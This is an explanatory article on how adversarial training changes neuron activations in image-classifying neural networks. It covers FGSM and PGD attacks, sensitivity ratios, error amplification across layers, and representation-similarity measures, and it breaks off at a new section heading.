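# How adversarial training changes neuron activations in deep neural networks

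## What are activations, gradient-based attacks and adversarial training?

Adversarial training trains a neural network on inputs altered to make it fail. It addresses a weakness of image classifiers, which assign a picture to a class such as "frog" or "truck". An attacker can make an otherwise accurate classifier give a wrong answer, often with high confidence, by changing every pixel by an amount too small to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates early attacks of this type to 1988, and in 2004 researchers demonstrated adversarial examples against spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to construct them for neural networks.

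In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network throughout training and adds the altered pictures, with their correct labels, to the training data. The finished network resists attacks much better than a standard one, though far from perfectly, and it usually makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Its activations also differ from those of a standard network.

### Neurons, channels and activations

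A deep network is a stack of layers, each of which turns a list of numbers into a new list. A neuron is one unit of a layer. It multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the products, plus a constant:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A simple function then turns this weighted sum into the neuron's output, called its activation. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero: a = max(0, z). A neuron whose weighted sum is −0.3 outputs zero unless a disturbance raises the sum by more than 0.3. As long as the sum stays positive, the activation changes by the same amount as the sum. So an attack can shift the activation of a neuron that is already on, meaning its activation is above zero, or it can switch neurons on and off. The last layer gives one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest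 score.

Most of the networks in this field are convolutional. Their layers consist of filters, small grids of weights (often 3 × 3) that slide across the image and compute a weighted sum at each position, using the same weights throughout. Each filter outputs a map of activations, called a channel. A layer with 64 filters on a 32 × 32 image produces 65,536 activations from 64 sets of weights, and researchers normally count it as 64 neurons. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, equate the output of one neuron with one channel. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) treats the learned filter as the network's basic unit of computation.

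The convention makes sense because all the values in a channel respond to the same pattern at different places. But to get one number per neuron, researchers have to summarise the map, and the choice of summary affects the result. If an attack raises a channel by 0.2 across the left half of the image and lowers it by 0.2 across the right half, the average activation stays the same, while the average absolute change is 0.2.

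### FGSM and PGD

Training works by gradients. The developer picks a loss L, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and computes how L would change with each weight. An attacker can use the same machinery with the weights held fixed and compute how L would change with each pixel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

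x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the clean image, y its correct class and θ the network's weights. The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per pixel value. The attack keeps only the sign of each entry, so it moves every pixel value up or down by ε.

This ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. For small images it is usually 8/255, or eight of the 256 brightness levels in a digital image. Some studies instead limit the total Euclidean length of the change, and the two types of budget can't be compared directly. The budget must be small enough that the image's correct label stays the same. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that if pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change each one by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, which no classifier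 could label correctly.

For a small change δ, the loss is roughly L(x) + δ·∇ₓL, where the dot product has one term per pixel value. FGSM uses the gradient's sign because each term is largest when δ has that sign and the full size ε at that pixel. The attack needs only one gradient computation, and it is the best possible within the budget as long as this linear approximation holds.

Over the full distance ε the approximation often fails. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes shorter steps of size α and computes a fresh gradient after each one:

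xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

After every step, the projection Π returns the image to the permitted range, which with a per-pixel budget means clipping each pixel. For example, if a pixel starts at 0.500, with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, four upward steps bring it to 0.531, the edge of the budget. A fifth would bring it to 0.539, so the projection puts it back at 0.531. The pixel can still move back down later if the gradient changes sign.

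Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on several test images, starting from 100,000 random points inside the budget for each image. The final losses were very similar even though the end points were far apart. They inferred that an attacker who uses only gradients will seldom do much better than PGD. Their experiments support this conjecture well, but isolated points with higher loss may still exist.

Both attacks as written are untargeted, meaning they succeed if the model gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses which wrong class the model should predict. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, gives the targeted form of FGSM, in which the chosen class replaces y and the attacker subtracts the step instead of adding it, to raise that class's probability. Targeted attacks are useful for studying activations because the experimenter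 knows in advance which class score the perturbation has to raise.

### Why many tiny changes add up

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 images in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose a neuron takes all 3,072 as inputs, with weights of average size 0.01. At ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, the attacker adds 0.031 to each input with a positive weight and subtracts 0.031 from each input with a negative weight. Each change raises the weighted sum by about 0.0003 on average. Together they raise it by 0.031 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96.

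If every pixel value changes by the same amount but with random signs, the effects on the neuron's input mostly cancel. The remaining change typically grows with the square root of the number of inputs. If all weights are equal in size, it comes to about 0.031 × 0.01 × √3,072, or 0.017. The two altered images would look about equally disturbed, but signs matched to the weights move the neuron's input about 55 times as far as random signs.

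Suppose pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the signs of the weights are unrelated to the picture. The weighted sum for a clean image then typically has a magnitude of about 0.32. An aligned perturbation can raise the sum from −0.32, where ReLU outputs zero, to 0.64, while random noise leaves the output at zero.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed that a perturbation aligned with the signs of a neuron's weights changes its activation by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average magnitude of the weights. This change grows with n even though the limit on each pixel, ε, stays fixed, which is why large inputs are so vulnerable. A 3 × 3 filter in the first layer of a convolutional network has only 27 inputs across three colour channels, so an aligned perturbation changes its activation only about five times as much as one with random signs. The rest of the effect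 has to build up in later layers.

Their experiments fit the arithmetic. A simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of FGSM images, at a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. People can still read the digits after a change that large because the images are nearly black and white. Deeper networks trained on images with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM images, compared with 17.9% for an adversarially trained network. Random noise rarely contains the harmful combination of signs, so training on it teaches a network little about resisting that combination.

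Goodfellow and colleagues went further and blamed adversarial examples as a whole on networks being too linear. A ReLU network is exactly linear only within a region of inputs where the same neurons stay on. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a clean image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that the path between them is markedly less linear than a path in a random direction. The paper presents this as a refutation of the linearity explanation. The finding counts against treating a whole network as one large weighted sum, though the sum for a single neuron is still exact. It also matters for activations, because a path that leaves a linear region switches at least one neuron on or off.

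Untrained networks can have this weakness too. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that, in a convolutional network with random weights, a single small gradient step flips a two-class decision with probability at least 95%. For an input of d numbers, the distance needed is roughly the input vector's length divided by √d, which is essentially the shortest possible. The proof covers smooth activation functions but not ReLU, and it assumes a fixed number of layers whose width does not grow too much. Even so, it suggests that networks are fragile from the start and stay fragile unless training makes them more robust.

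### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues wrote down what training should do about it as a single objective:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part, the maximum, is the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation that makes the loss largest for each training image. The outer part is ordinary training, except that it adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. In practice, the developer takes a batch of images, runs a few steps of PGD on each, updates the weights once on the results, and discards the perturbations before the next batch. The perturbations have to be fresh because every update changes the network's weak points. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, still state the problem in this form,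 with ten PGD steps in the inner loop.

The inner loop makes the method slow. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps on CIFAR-10, which add seven gradient computations to every update, so training takes about eight times the work. FGSM adds only one, and Goodfellow and colleagues used it to train on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. But Mądry and colleagues found that when larger perturbations were allowed, FGSM-trained networks overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and remained vulnerable to PGD. Network size also matters, because small networks that could learn the task from clean images ended up assigning every image to the same class when trained against PGD.

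How robust a network appears depends on the attack used to test it. Here are two adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, nine years apart, both trained with PGD at ε = 8/255:

| Test | Mądry and colleagues, wide ResNet | Gonçalves and colleagues, ResNet-18 baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 87.3% | 85.0% |
| FGSM | 56.1% | 57.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | 49.1% |
| PGD, 100 steps | not tested | 47.5% |
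| AutoAttack | not tested | 44.3% |

AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks that most current comparisons use. The ResNet-18's accuracy is almost 13 points lower under AutoAttack than under FGSM, with the same network and perturbation budget. Activation measurements also depend on the strength of the attack, so if a network's activations barely change under FGSM, the attack may just have been weak.

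The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the number of steps. In a white-box attack, as NIST defines it, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and weights, and can compute exact gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks lie in between. Some black-box attackers construct the perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it transfers to the target. Mądry and colleagues tried this on their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy was 45.8% under white-box PGD, 64.2% when the perturbations came from an independently trained copy, and 86.0%, barely below its clean accuracy, when they came from a standard network. Any study that perturbs images to attack a standard network and feeds the same images to an adversarially trained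 one will therefore make the second network look far steadier than it is.

An adaptive attack is a white-box attack designed with full knowledge of the defence it faces. Such attacks are needed because some defences disrupt the attacker's gradients without removing the weakness, a problem called gradient obfuscation. For instance, a layer that keeps only the largest activations has a selection step with no useful gradient, so plain PGD can fail. The attacker can replace that step with a smooth approximation and use its gradients for the attack. NIST reports that one team circumvented 13 published defences with adaptive attacks, and it counts adversarial training among the few approaches that have held up.

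### The price in clean accuracy

Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Clean accuracy falls further as the perturbation budget grows. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained the same ResNet-18 at several budgets and measured clean accuracy of 94.5% when training without attacks, 93.4% at 1/255, 89.2% at 4/255 and 86.3% at 8/255.

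Newer methods have narrowed the gap but not closed it. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 published robust networks with standard ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean images than standard networks of the same architecture or, in many cases, a related one. Counting only exact matches, the gap is 7.9 points. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the gap for exact matches is 14 points. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the comparison classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.3% under AutoAttack. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that raises both clean and robust accuracy relative to ordinary PGD training.

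Part of the remaining shortfall may come from the test itself. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, showed people the attacked images that its best network got wrong, and people misclassified many of them too. The attack budget was evidently large enough to spoil the images that people also got wrong, so no change inside the network could be expected to help with those.

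### Movement and cause

Researchers compare a network's activations on a clean image and on its attacked version to see how the attack affects the processing between input and output, which accuracy does not measure. The comparison can address how much activations change, which neurons are affected, and which changes cause the error.

Distance is the easiest to measure. Zhang and colleagues average the absolute change of each neuron over many image pairs and call the result neuron sensitivity. This number is hard to interpret without knowing the neuron's usual output, since a shift of 0.5 is large for a neuron that normally outputs 0.2 but trivial for one that outputs 20. A layer's total shift also doesn't show which neurons changed, or in which direction. In a layer with 512 channels, the same total can come from small changes in all of them or large changes in ten, and some neurons may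 rise while others fall.

It is harder to measure how much a neuron contributes to an error, because its effect depends on what later layers do with its output. For example, two neurons might feed directly into the score of the wrong class. One moves by 0.5 and has an outgoing weight of 0.01, so it adds 0.005 to the score. The other moves by only 0.05 but has a weight of 2, so it adds 0.1. The second neuron contributes twenty times as much to the error, although it moves a tenth as far. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure importance separately, as activation times outgoing weight, for the layer just before the class scores. *One Neuron to Fool Them All* (2020) also uses the term neuron sensitivity, but defines it as the smallest change to one neuron's output that flips the prediction. This measures how much a change would matter if it occurred, but an actual attack may never produce it.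 *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applies Shapley values to filters. These values credit each neuron with its average contribution across many combinations of neurons.

Attempts to identify what neurons represent have a similar gap. Researchers can match a channel to a concept such as "tree" by checking whether it is active where trees appear. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that such a match does not establish whether removing the channel would affect how the network handles trees. Likewise, a change in a neuron's activation under attack does not establish that the neuron contributes to the error. Showing that requires an intervention, such as holding the neuron at its value on the clean image while the rest of the network processes the attacked image, then checking whether the correct answer returns.

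## How far do activations move under attack, and how does the shift grow through the layers?

Attacks move activations farther in standard networks than in adversarially trained ones. PGD at a budget of 8/255 changes each pixel value by at most about 3% of its range, but it can change the activations in a standard network's deep layers by more than their own size. In the same layers of an adversarially trained network, activations move between a third and three fifths as far.

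### The shift of a single neuron

For a neuron whose map a has d values, Zhang and colleagues calculate neuron sensitivity from pairs of a clean image x and its attacked version x':

sensitivity = average over pairs of [ Σ |a(x) − a(x')| / d ]

Suppose a map has the four values 2, 0, 1 and 1, and the attack turns them into 1.5, 0.5, 1 and 2. The absolute changes are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 1, so the sensitivity for this pair is 2/4, or 0.5. Rises and falls count equally, so a neuron that an attack strengthens can have the same sensitivity as one it weakens.

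Raw sensitivity is a poor basis for comparing two networks, because shrinking a network's activations is enough to lower it. If we divide one layer's weights and biases by ten in a trained ReLU network and multiply the next layer's weights by ten, the next layer computes the same sums as before, because ReLU preserves proportions. Every prediction stays the same, on clean and attacked images alike, but the neurons in the rescaled layer are a tenth as sensitive. Adversarial training could shrink activations this way without making the network more robust. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) similarly reports that the disturbance inside a network is easy to see in pictures of its activation maps but hard to compare between networks with different architectures or training methods.

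The sensitivity ratio removes the effect of scale by dividing the change by the size of the clean activation:

sensitivity ratio = average over pairs of [ Σ |a(x) − a(x')| / Σ |a(x)| ]

In the example, the total change is 2 and the clean values add up to 4, so the ratio is 0.5. Dividing all the activations by ten doesn't change the ratio, because both sums shrink equally. A ratio above 1 means the neuron's output changed by more than its clean size.

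### The same network, trained twice

Zhang and colleagues applied both measures to VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers. They trained one version on clean CIFAR-10 images only and another on an equal mix of clean images and PGD images, made with ten attack steps and a budget of 8/255. The standard network classified 91.1% of clean test images correctly and the adversarially trained one 85.1%. Under PGD at 2/255, accuracy fell to 20.6% for the standard network and 72.2% for the adversarially trained one. At 8/255, it fell to 0.1% and 37.2%, respectively.

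The sensitivity ratios differ widely too. Here they are for the tenth and the thirteenth convolutional layer, conv10 and conv13, measured before ReLU:

| Layer | PGD budget | Standard network | Adversarially trained network | Standard divided by adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv10 | 1/255 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 7.8 |
| conv10 | 8/255 | 1.18 | 0.42 | 2.8 |
| conv13 | 1/255 | 1.08 | 0.11 | 9.8 |
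| conv13 | 8/255 | 1.88 | 0.66 | 2.8 |

Under the weak attack, the standard network's activations shift about eight to ten times as much as the adversarially trained network's. Under the strong attack, they shift about three times as much. In conv12, the ratio falls from about five under the weak attack to less than two under the strong one.

The gap narrows mainly because the standard network's shift levels off. Its conv13 ratio is 1.08 at 1/255, 1.48 at 2/255 and 1.75 at 4/255, and then barely rises. In the adversarially trained network, the ratio keeps growing with the budget, and an attack eight times as strong moves conv13 six times as far. Saturation seems a likelier explanation for the standard network's leveling off than the one Zhang and colleagues give, which is that its intermediate layers filter out some of the noise. Two unrelated activation maps of equal magnitude, with values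 spread in a bell curve around zero, differ by about 1.4 times the magnitude of either. The standard network's conv13 passes that ratio at 2/255, when the attack already fools the network on most images, so larger budgets can add little further change.

PGD at 8/255 shifts the activations of conv10, conv11 and conv13 in the adversarially trained network less than PGD at 1/255 shifts them in the standard network. For conv12, the two shifts are about equal. So an attacker needs roughly eight times the budget, or more, to cause the same relative disturbance in these layers of the adversarially trained network.

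Even so, a modest shift can greatly reduce accuracy. In the adversarially trained network, an attack at 4/255 shifts conv13's activations by only 0.42 of their clean size, but accuracy still drops from 85.1% to 57.5%.

Zhang and colleagues also found that adversarial training lowered raw sensitivities in two other networks, Inception-v3 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on 200 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Raw sensitivities don't account for the scale of the activations, so the ratios from VGG-16 are stronger evidence.

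### Why the ratio jumps after ReLU

The same ratios are much higher after ReLU sets the negative sums to zero. At 8/255, the standard network's ratio rises from 1.18 to 9.96 at the tenth layer, and from 1.54 to 20.59 at the twelfth. In the adversarially trained network, it rises from 0.66 to 8.24 at the thirteenth. The ratio falls again at the next convolutional layer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ReLU steps amplify the error and the convolutional layers counteract this.

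ReLU can't enlarge the difference between a clean and an attacked weighted sum. If both sums are positive, the difference stays the same. If one is negative, it shrinks, and if both are, it disappears. The relative change jumps after ReLU because its denominator, the total absolute value of the clean map, shrinks even more than the difference does. Suppose a channel has the weighted sums −0.5, −0.4, 0.02 and −0.6 on a clean image, and −0.2, 0.1, 0.12 and −0.5 on the attacked one. The absolute changes add up to 1.0 and the absolute clean sums to 1.52, so the ratio is 0.66. After ReLU, the clean map is 0, 0, 0.02, 0 and the attacked map is 0, 0.1, 0.12, 0. The total change is now 0.2, but the clean total is only 0.02, so the ratio is 10.

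A channel that is almost silent on clean images can therefore have a very large ratio, and a few such channels can dominate a layer's average. The ratio is undefined for a channel that is completely silent on a clean image. A few nearly silent channels seem to dominate the standard network's average after the twelfth ReLU, where the ratios vary between 17 and 21 with no clear trend from 2/255 to 8/255, while the ratios before ReLU rise steadily.

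The jump is meaningful because the next layer does receive activity where there was almost none. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* shows the same effect in pictures of a ResNet-50's activation maps, which under attack become active in parts of the image with no relevant content. But ratios before and after ReLU measure different things, so only ratios taken at the same point in two networks are worth comparing.

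### Growth from layer to layer

The attacker's budget limits the change to each pixel but not the change to activations in later layers. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) described how the disturbance grows as it passes through a network and called this the error amplification effect. For each layer, they divided the total change in activation by the total clean activation, so that channels that are barely active don't dominate the ratio. They measured this ratio on 30 attacked ImageNet images in an Inception-v3 network, with a budget of 16/255.

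They discovered the effect when a denoiser, a second network they had trained to restore the pixels of attacked images, failed as a defence. In a test at 16/255, it cut the average difference from the clean image from 0.044 to 0.016, but accuracy didn't improve (14.4% without the denoiser, 13.8% with it). The remaining perturbation grew from layer to layer, and by the top layer it was almost as large as without the denoiser.

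Liao and colleagues then trained the denoiser to restore the classifier's output scores instead of the pixels. Accuracy on the same attacks rose to 69.2%, and the disturbance at the last layer fell close to the level that random noise produces. Yet the repaired images differed more from the originals in their pixels than the attacked images did, so the size of a change in the pixels predicts poorly how large the change will be deep in the network. The accuracy figure overstates the strength of the defence, because the attacker didn't know about the denoiser. An adaptive attack would target both networks together.

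In VGG-16, Zhang and colleagues found the same growth under PGD. Their layer-by-layer curves cover only the most sensitive neurons of each layer, so they overstate the shift of a typical neuron. Zhang and colleagues report that the ratio, which measures the relative disturbance, climbs faster in the standard network. That is true of the amount added per layer, but not of the growth factor from conv10 to conv12. At 1/255, the ratio rises from 0.47 to 0.83 in the standard network, a factor of 1.8, and from 0.06 to 0.16 in the adversarially trained network, a factor of about 2.7. The adversarially trained network still ends up with a smaller ratio because the disturbance is already much smaller when it reaches conv10, and because conv13 reduces the ratio from 0.16 to 0.11, while in the standard network it keeps growing. Adversarial training evidently doesn't dampen every layer equally. The pattern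 at 8/255 is similar.

### How much a layer can stretch a shift

Linear algebra puts a limit on the growth. Write δ for the list of differences between a layer's attacked and clean activations. The next layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds constants. The constants are the same for both images and cancel, so the weighted sums differ by Wδ. How much longer Wδ is than δ depends on the direction of δ, and the largest possible factor is called the largest singular value of W, or σ_max(W). ReLU can't enlarge the difference afterwards, so for layer l:

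‖δₗ‖ ≤ σ_max(Wₗ) · ‖δₗ₋₁‖

The bars stand for Euclidean length. The formula also covers convolution, which is multiplication by a matrix with many repeated entries. Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026) use this bound in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* to argue that a defence should treat layers differently.

The factors by which layers stretch a shift multiply through the network. If each of 13 layers can stretch a shift by a factor of at most 1.1, the whole network can stretch it by at most about 3.5. If the limit per layer is 1.5, the limit for the network is about 195. A deep network can therefore turn an imperceptible input change into a large shift in activations.

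A layer with a singular value above 1 can enlarge the shift but doesn't have to. The shift would reach the bound only if it left each layer pointing in exactly the direction the next layer stretches most, and ReLU let all of it through. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, point out that the bound can be arbitrarily loose because it has to hold for every possible input, including those that look like no real image. The bound also limits only the absolute shift, not its ratio to the clean activations. A layer that doubles both leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio grows only if a layer stretches the shift more than it stretches the clean activations.

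Roth and colleagues therefore looked at the stretching around actual images. For a small perturbation, the network up to a given layer acts like a single matrix J, the product of the weight matrices with zeros in place of the neurons that are off for that image. J's largest singular value is the largest factor by which a small change to this image can grow, and the corresponding direction is the worst perturbation of a given length. PGD comes close to finding it. Each step runs the image forward through the network and the gradient back, which is nearly the same as a round of the power method, a procedure for computing the direction a matrix stretches most. The power method needs several rounds and FGSM performs only one, which helps explain why FGSM is weaker and why training on it protects less well against PGD.

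The measurements fit this account. In a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, Roth and colleagues extracted J for 200 test images and found that attack perturbations line up strongly with the directions that J stretches most. Adversarial training lowered J's singular values considerably. Penalizing the largest singular value of each layer's weights had almost no effect on J and added little robustness. Penalizing the largest singular value of J itself at the training images, however, made the network as robust as adversarial training did.

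They also proved that the two methods are equivalent if the budget is too small to switch any neuron on or off, the attack maximises the distance between the clean and the attacked scores, and its steps are very large. Real attacks do switch neurons, but adversarially trained networks stay close to linear up to about the budget of their training, so the equivalence roughly holds there. Adversarial training also enlarges the region around each image in which the same neurons stay on, but not the region around random inputs that resemble no image. It makes the network steadier near real images, while the penalty on each layer's weights applies to all possible inputs, which explains why adversarial training succeeds where the penalty fails.

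### Gaussian noise

Random noise rarely points in a direction that the network stretches strongly. Suppose a matrix with 1,000 inputs stretches one direction by a factor of 10 and halves all the others. An attack that shifts the input along the stretched direction grows tenfold. A random shift has only a small part of its length in that direction, so it shrinks to about 0.6 of its original size.

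Liao and colleagues found a similar pattern in Inception-v3, where Gaussian noise disturbed the top layer far less than the attack did. In the standard VGG-16, the ratio rises with depth under PGD, but under noise it peaks at the third layer, drops suddenly, and then grows again. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the early filters respond to fine-grained patterns, which random noise is full of.

Adversarial training also helps against random noise, although its training images contain none. The adversarially trained network is less accurate than the standard one on clean images, but at the mildest of five noise levels it classified 84.9% of images correctly, compared with 82.7% for the standard network. At the strongest level, the scores were 79.5% and 39.9%.

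### Comparing whole layers

Sensitivity compares a neuron's activations on two versions of an image. It can't compare two networks, or two layers of one network, because a neuron in one has no natural counterpart in the other. Researchers instead use measures of representation similarity. The most popular is centred kernel alignment (CKA), from *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019).

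CKA compares layers by the relations between images. Researchers feed the same images, say 1,000 of them, through both layers. For each layer they subtract every neuron's average and compute the dot product between the activations of each pair of images. The result is a table with 1,000 rows and columns that records which images produce similar activations. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables. It is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. If X and Y hold the centred activations, with one row per image and one column per neuron, the formula is:

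CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

The bars now stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The two layers may have different numbers of neurons, and reordering or rescaling all of a layer's neurons doesn't affect the score. CKA can also miss a shift that the sensitivity ratio would detect. If an attack added the same pattern to every image's activations, subtracting the averages would remove it, and CKA would stay at 1.

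In *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, Cianfarani, Zhao and colleagues (2022) compared every pair of layers within standard and adversarially trained networks, using CIFAR-10 and two small subsets of ImageNet. In a standard network, the layers form blocks, and only layers in the same block resemble each other. In the adversarially trained networks the blocks were fainter, and even layers far apart were similar. As the training budget grew, the blocks faded further and then disappeared. Cianfarani and colleagues interpret this as weaker specialisation, with successive layers transforming their input less.

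They suspect that this contributes to the loss of clean accuracy. Narrower networks showed the same effect as networks trained at a larger budget, which suggests that adversarial training uses more of a network's capacity. But making the networks ten times wider hardly restored the blocks, so a shortage of neurons can't be the whole explanation. They stress that they found only correlations. Nobody has yet made the layers of an adversarially trained network more distinct to see whether its clean accuracy recovers.

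They also compared activations on clean images with those on their attacked versions, layer by layer. In standard networks, the two were very similar in the early layers, up to a third of the way through the network on the ImageNet subsets, but almost completely dissimilar by the last layer. In adversarially trained networks, they stayed similar nearly throughout and diverged only in about the last ten layers. This is consistent with the sensitivity ratio growing with depth. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) also found that clean and attacked images stay similar in adversarially trained networks, under several learning schemes, including ones that don't learn from class labels alone. It reports that similarity near the end of the network matters most for robustness.

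Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2024), in *Not So Robust after All*, asked how such networks represent clean and attacked samples when the attack differs from the one in training. They used a related measure, SVCCA, which reduces each set of activations to its main directions and then finds the combinations that correlate best between the two sets. A score of 1 means that the clean and attacked representations match perfectly. They tested three ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. One had standard training, one had trained against PGD with a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length, and one had trained against PGD with a per-pixel limit:

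| Attack and budget | Standard | Trained with a length limit | Trained with a per-pixel limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, length 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| PGD, 0.025 per pixel | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| PGD, 0.25 per pixel | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| FGSM, 0.25 per pixel | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

As in VGG-16, adversarial training helps less as the attack gets stronger, and under the largest FGSM attack the standard network scores highest. That attack's perturbation budget is about eight times the one used to train the per-pixel network, and the changes to the image are easy to see.

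Garaev and colleagues conclude that attacks with a per-pixel limit disturb representations more than attacks with a limit on the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, and warn that testing only with the latter gives a false sense of security. The warning is sound for the budgets researchers normally use, but the per-pixel budgets allow larger perturbations. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.025 has a Euclidean length of about 1.4, more than five times the length-limited attack's maximum of 0.25. The per-pixel attacks may do more damage simply because their perturbations are larger.

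### Do adversarially trained networks resemble each other?

Jones and colleagues proposed in 2022, based on CKA scores from ImageNet networks, that all adversarially trained networks end up with similar representations. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) supports this using a variant of CKA, which showed that the layers of different networks became more alike as the training budget increased. If the proposal is right, findings about the neurons of one adversarially trained network would probably hold for the rest.

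CKA may be an unsuitable measure, though. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) found that it gives high scores to nearly all pairs of networks with similar training, whether or not they ignore the same changes to an image. A measure designed to test for these shared invariances rose with adversarial training, even between different architectures.

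*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) repeated the comparison with CKA and three other measures. On the full ImageNet, all four showed networks becoming more similar as robustness increased, so the original result wasn't specific to CKA. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only the measure that checks whether each image has the same nearest neighbours in both networks showed a significant trend.

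Predictions didn't converge on any of these datasets. As robustness increased, pairs of networks agreed less often about the class of an ordinary image. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the last layer, which turns the representation into class scores. Retraining only that layer brought the predictions closer together.

They found more agreement between networks when they tested which parts of an image the networks use. They took an image of one class and adjusted its pixels until a network represented it almost like a chosen image of another class. With a standard network, the result still looked like the starting image. With an adversarially trained one, recognisable parts of the other image appeared, such as a fish's fins without the dark water behind it. When they showed these altered images to other networks with the same training, more robust networks had more similar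 representations on all three datasets.

Adversarial training thus pushes networks towards using the same visual features, but doesn't make the networks interchangeable. Much of the neuron-level evidence comes from CIFAR-10, where convergence between networks was least consistent for ordinary images, so a result from one VGG-16 needs checking in other networks.

### A vision transformer trained on blur and noise

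Most of these studies examine convolutional networks. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and lets each patch draw on information from all the others. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, took a trained vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and trained it further on 10,000 ImageNet images corrupted with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise, at three strengths each. Despite the title, they didn't use FGSM, PGD or any other gradient attack, so the corruptions weren't chosen to fool the network.

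After extra training on the strongest blur, accuracy on newly blurred images rose from 64.9% to 75.3%. Training on blur didn't help with noise, or vice versa. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, whereas adversarial training usually lowers it.

To see where the improvement arose, Gao and colleagues applied the network's final classifier to the output of each earlier layer. Among corrupted images for which the correct class ranked first at some layer, it reached that rank at an earlier layer after the extra training. This effect was clearer for blur than for noise. In the middle to late layers, the probability of the correct class rose above its probability in the original network.

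Gao and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on the network's second-to-last layer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, here with 32 times as many features as activations. The similarity between the features activated by a clean image and those activated by its corrupted version was almost the same before and after the extra training, which suggests that the training did not make the features much steadier. They take this to mean that the gain in accuracy may not depend on fundamental changes in what the network represents.

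This differs from VGG-16, where adversarial training cut the relative shift in deep layers by a factor of 1.7 to 10, depending on the layer and the strength of the attack. The two results don't contradict each other, because the networks were trained differently. The transformer had already finished its training and then made at most ten passes through a small set of corrupted images, while VGG-16 trained against a PGD attack that kept adapting to its current weights. A network may cope with blur by making better use of features it already has, but still need different features to withstand an attack that searches for its most sensitive directions. Repeating the sparse-autoencoder comparison on a transformer trained against PGD would test this.

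## Which neurons does an attack strengthen, and which does it weaken?

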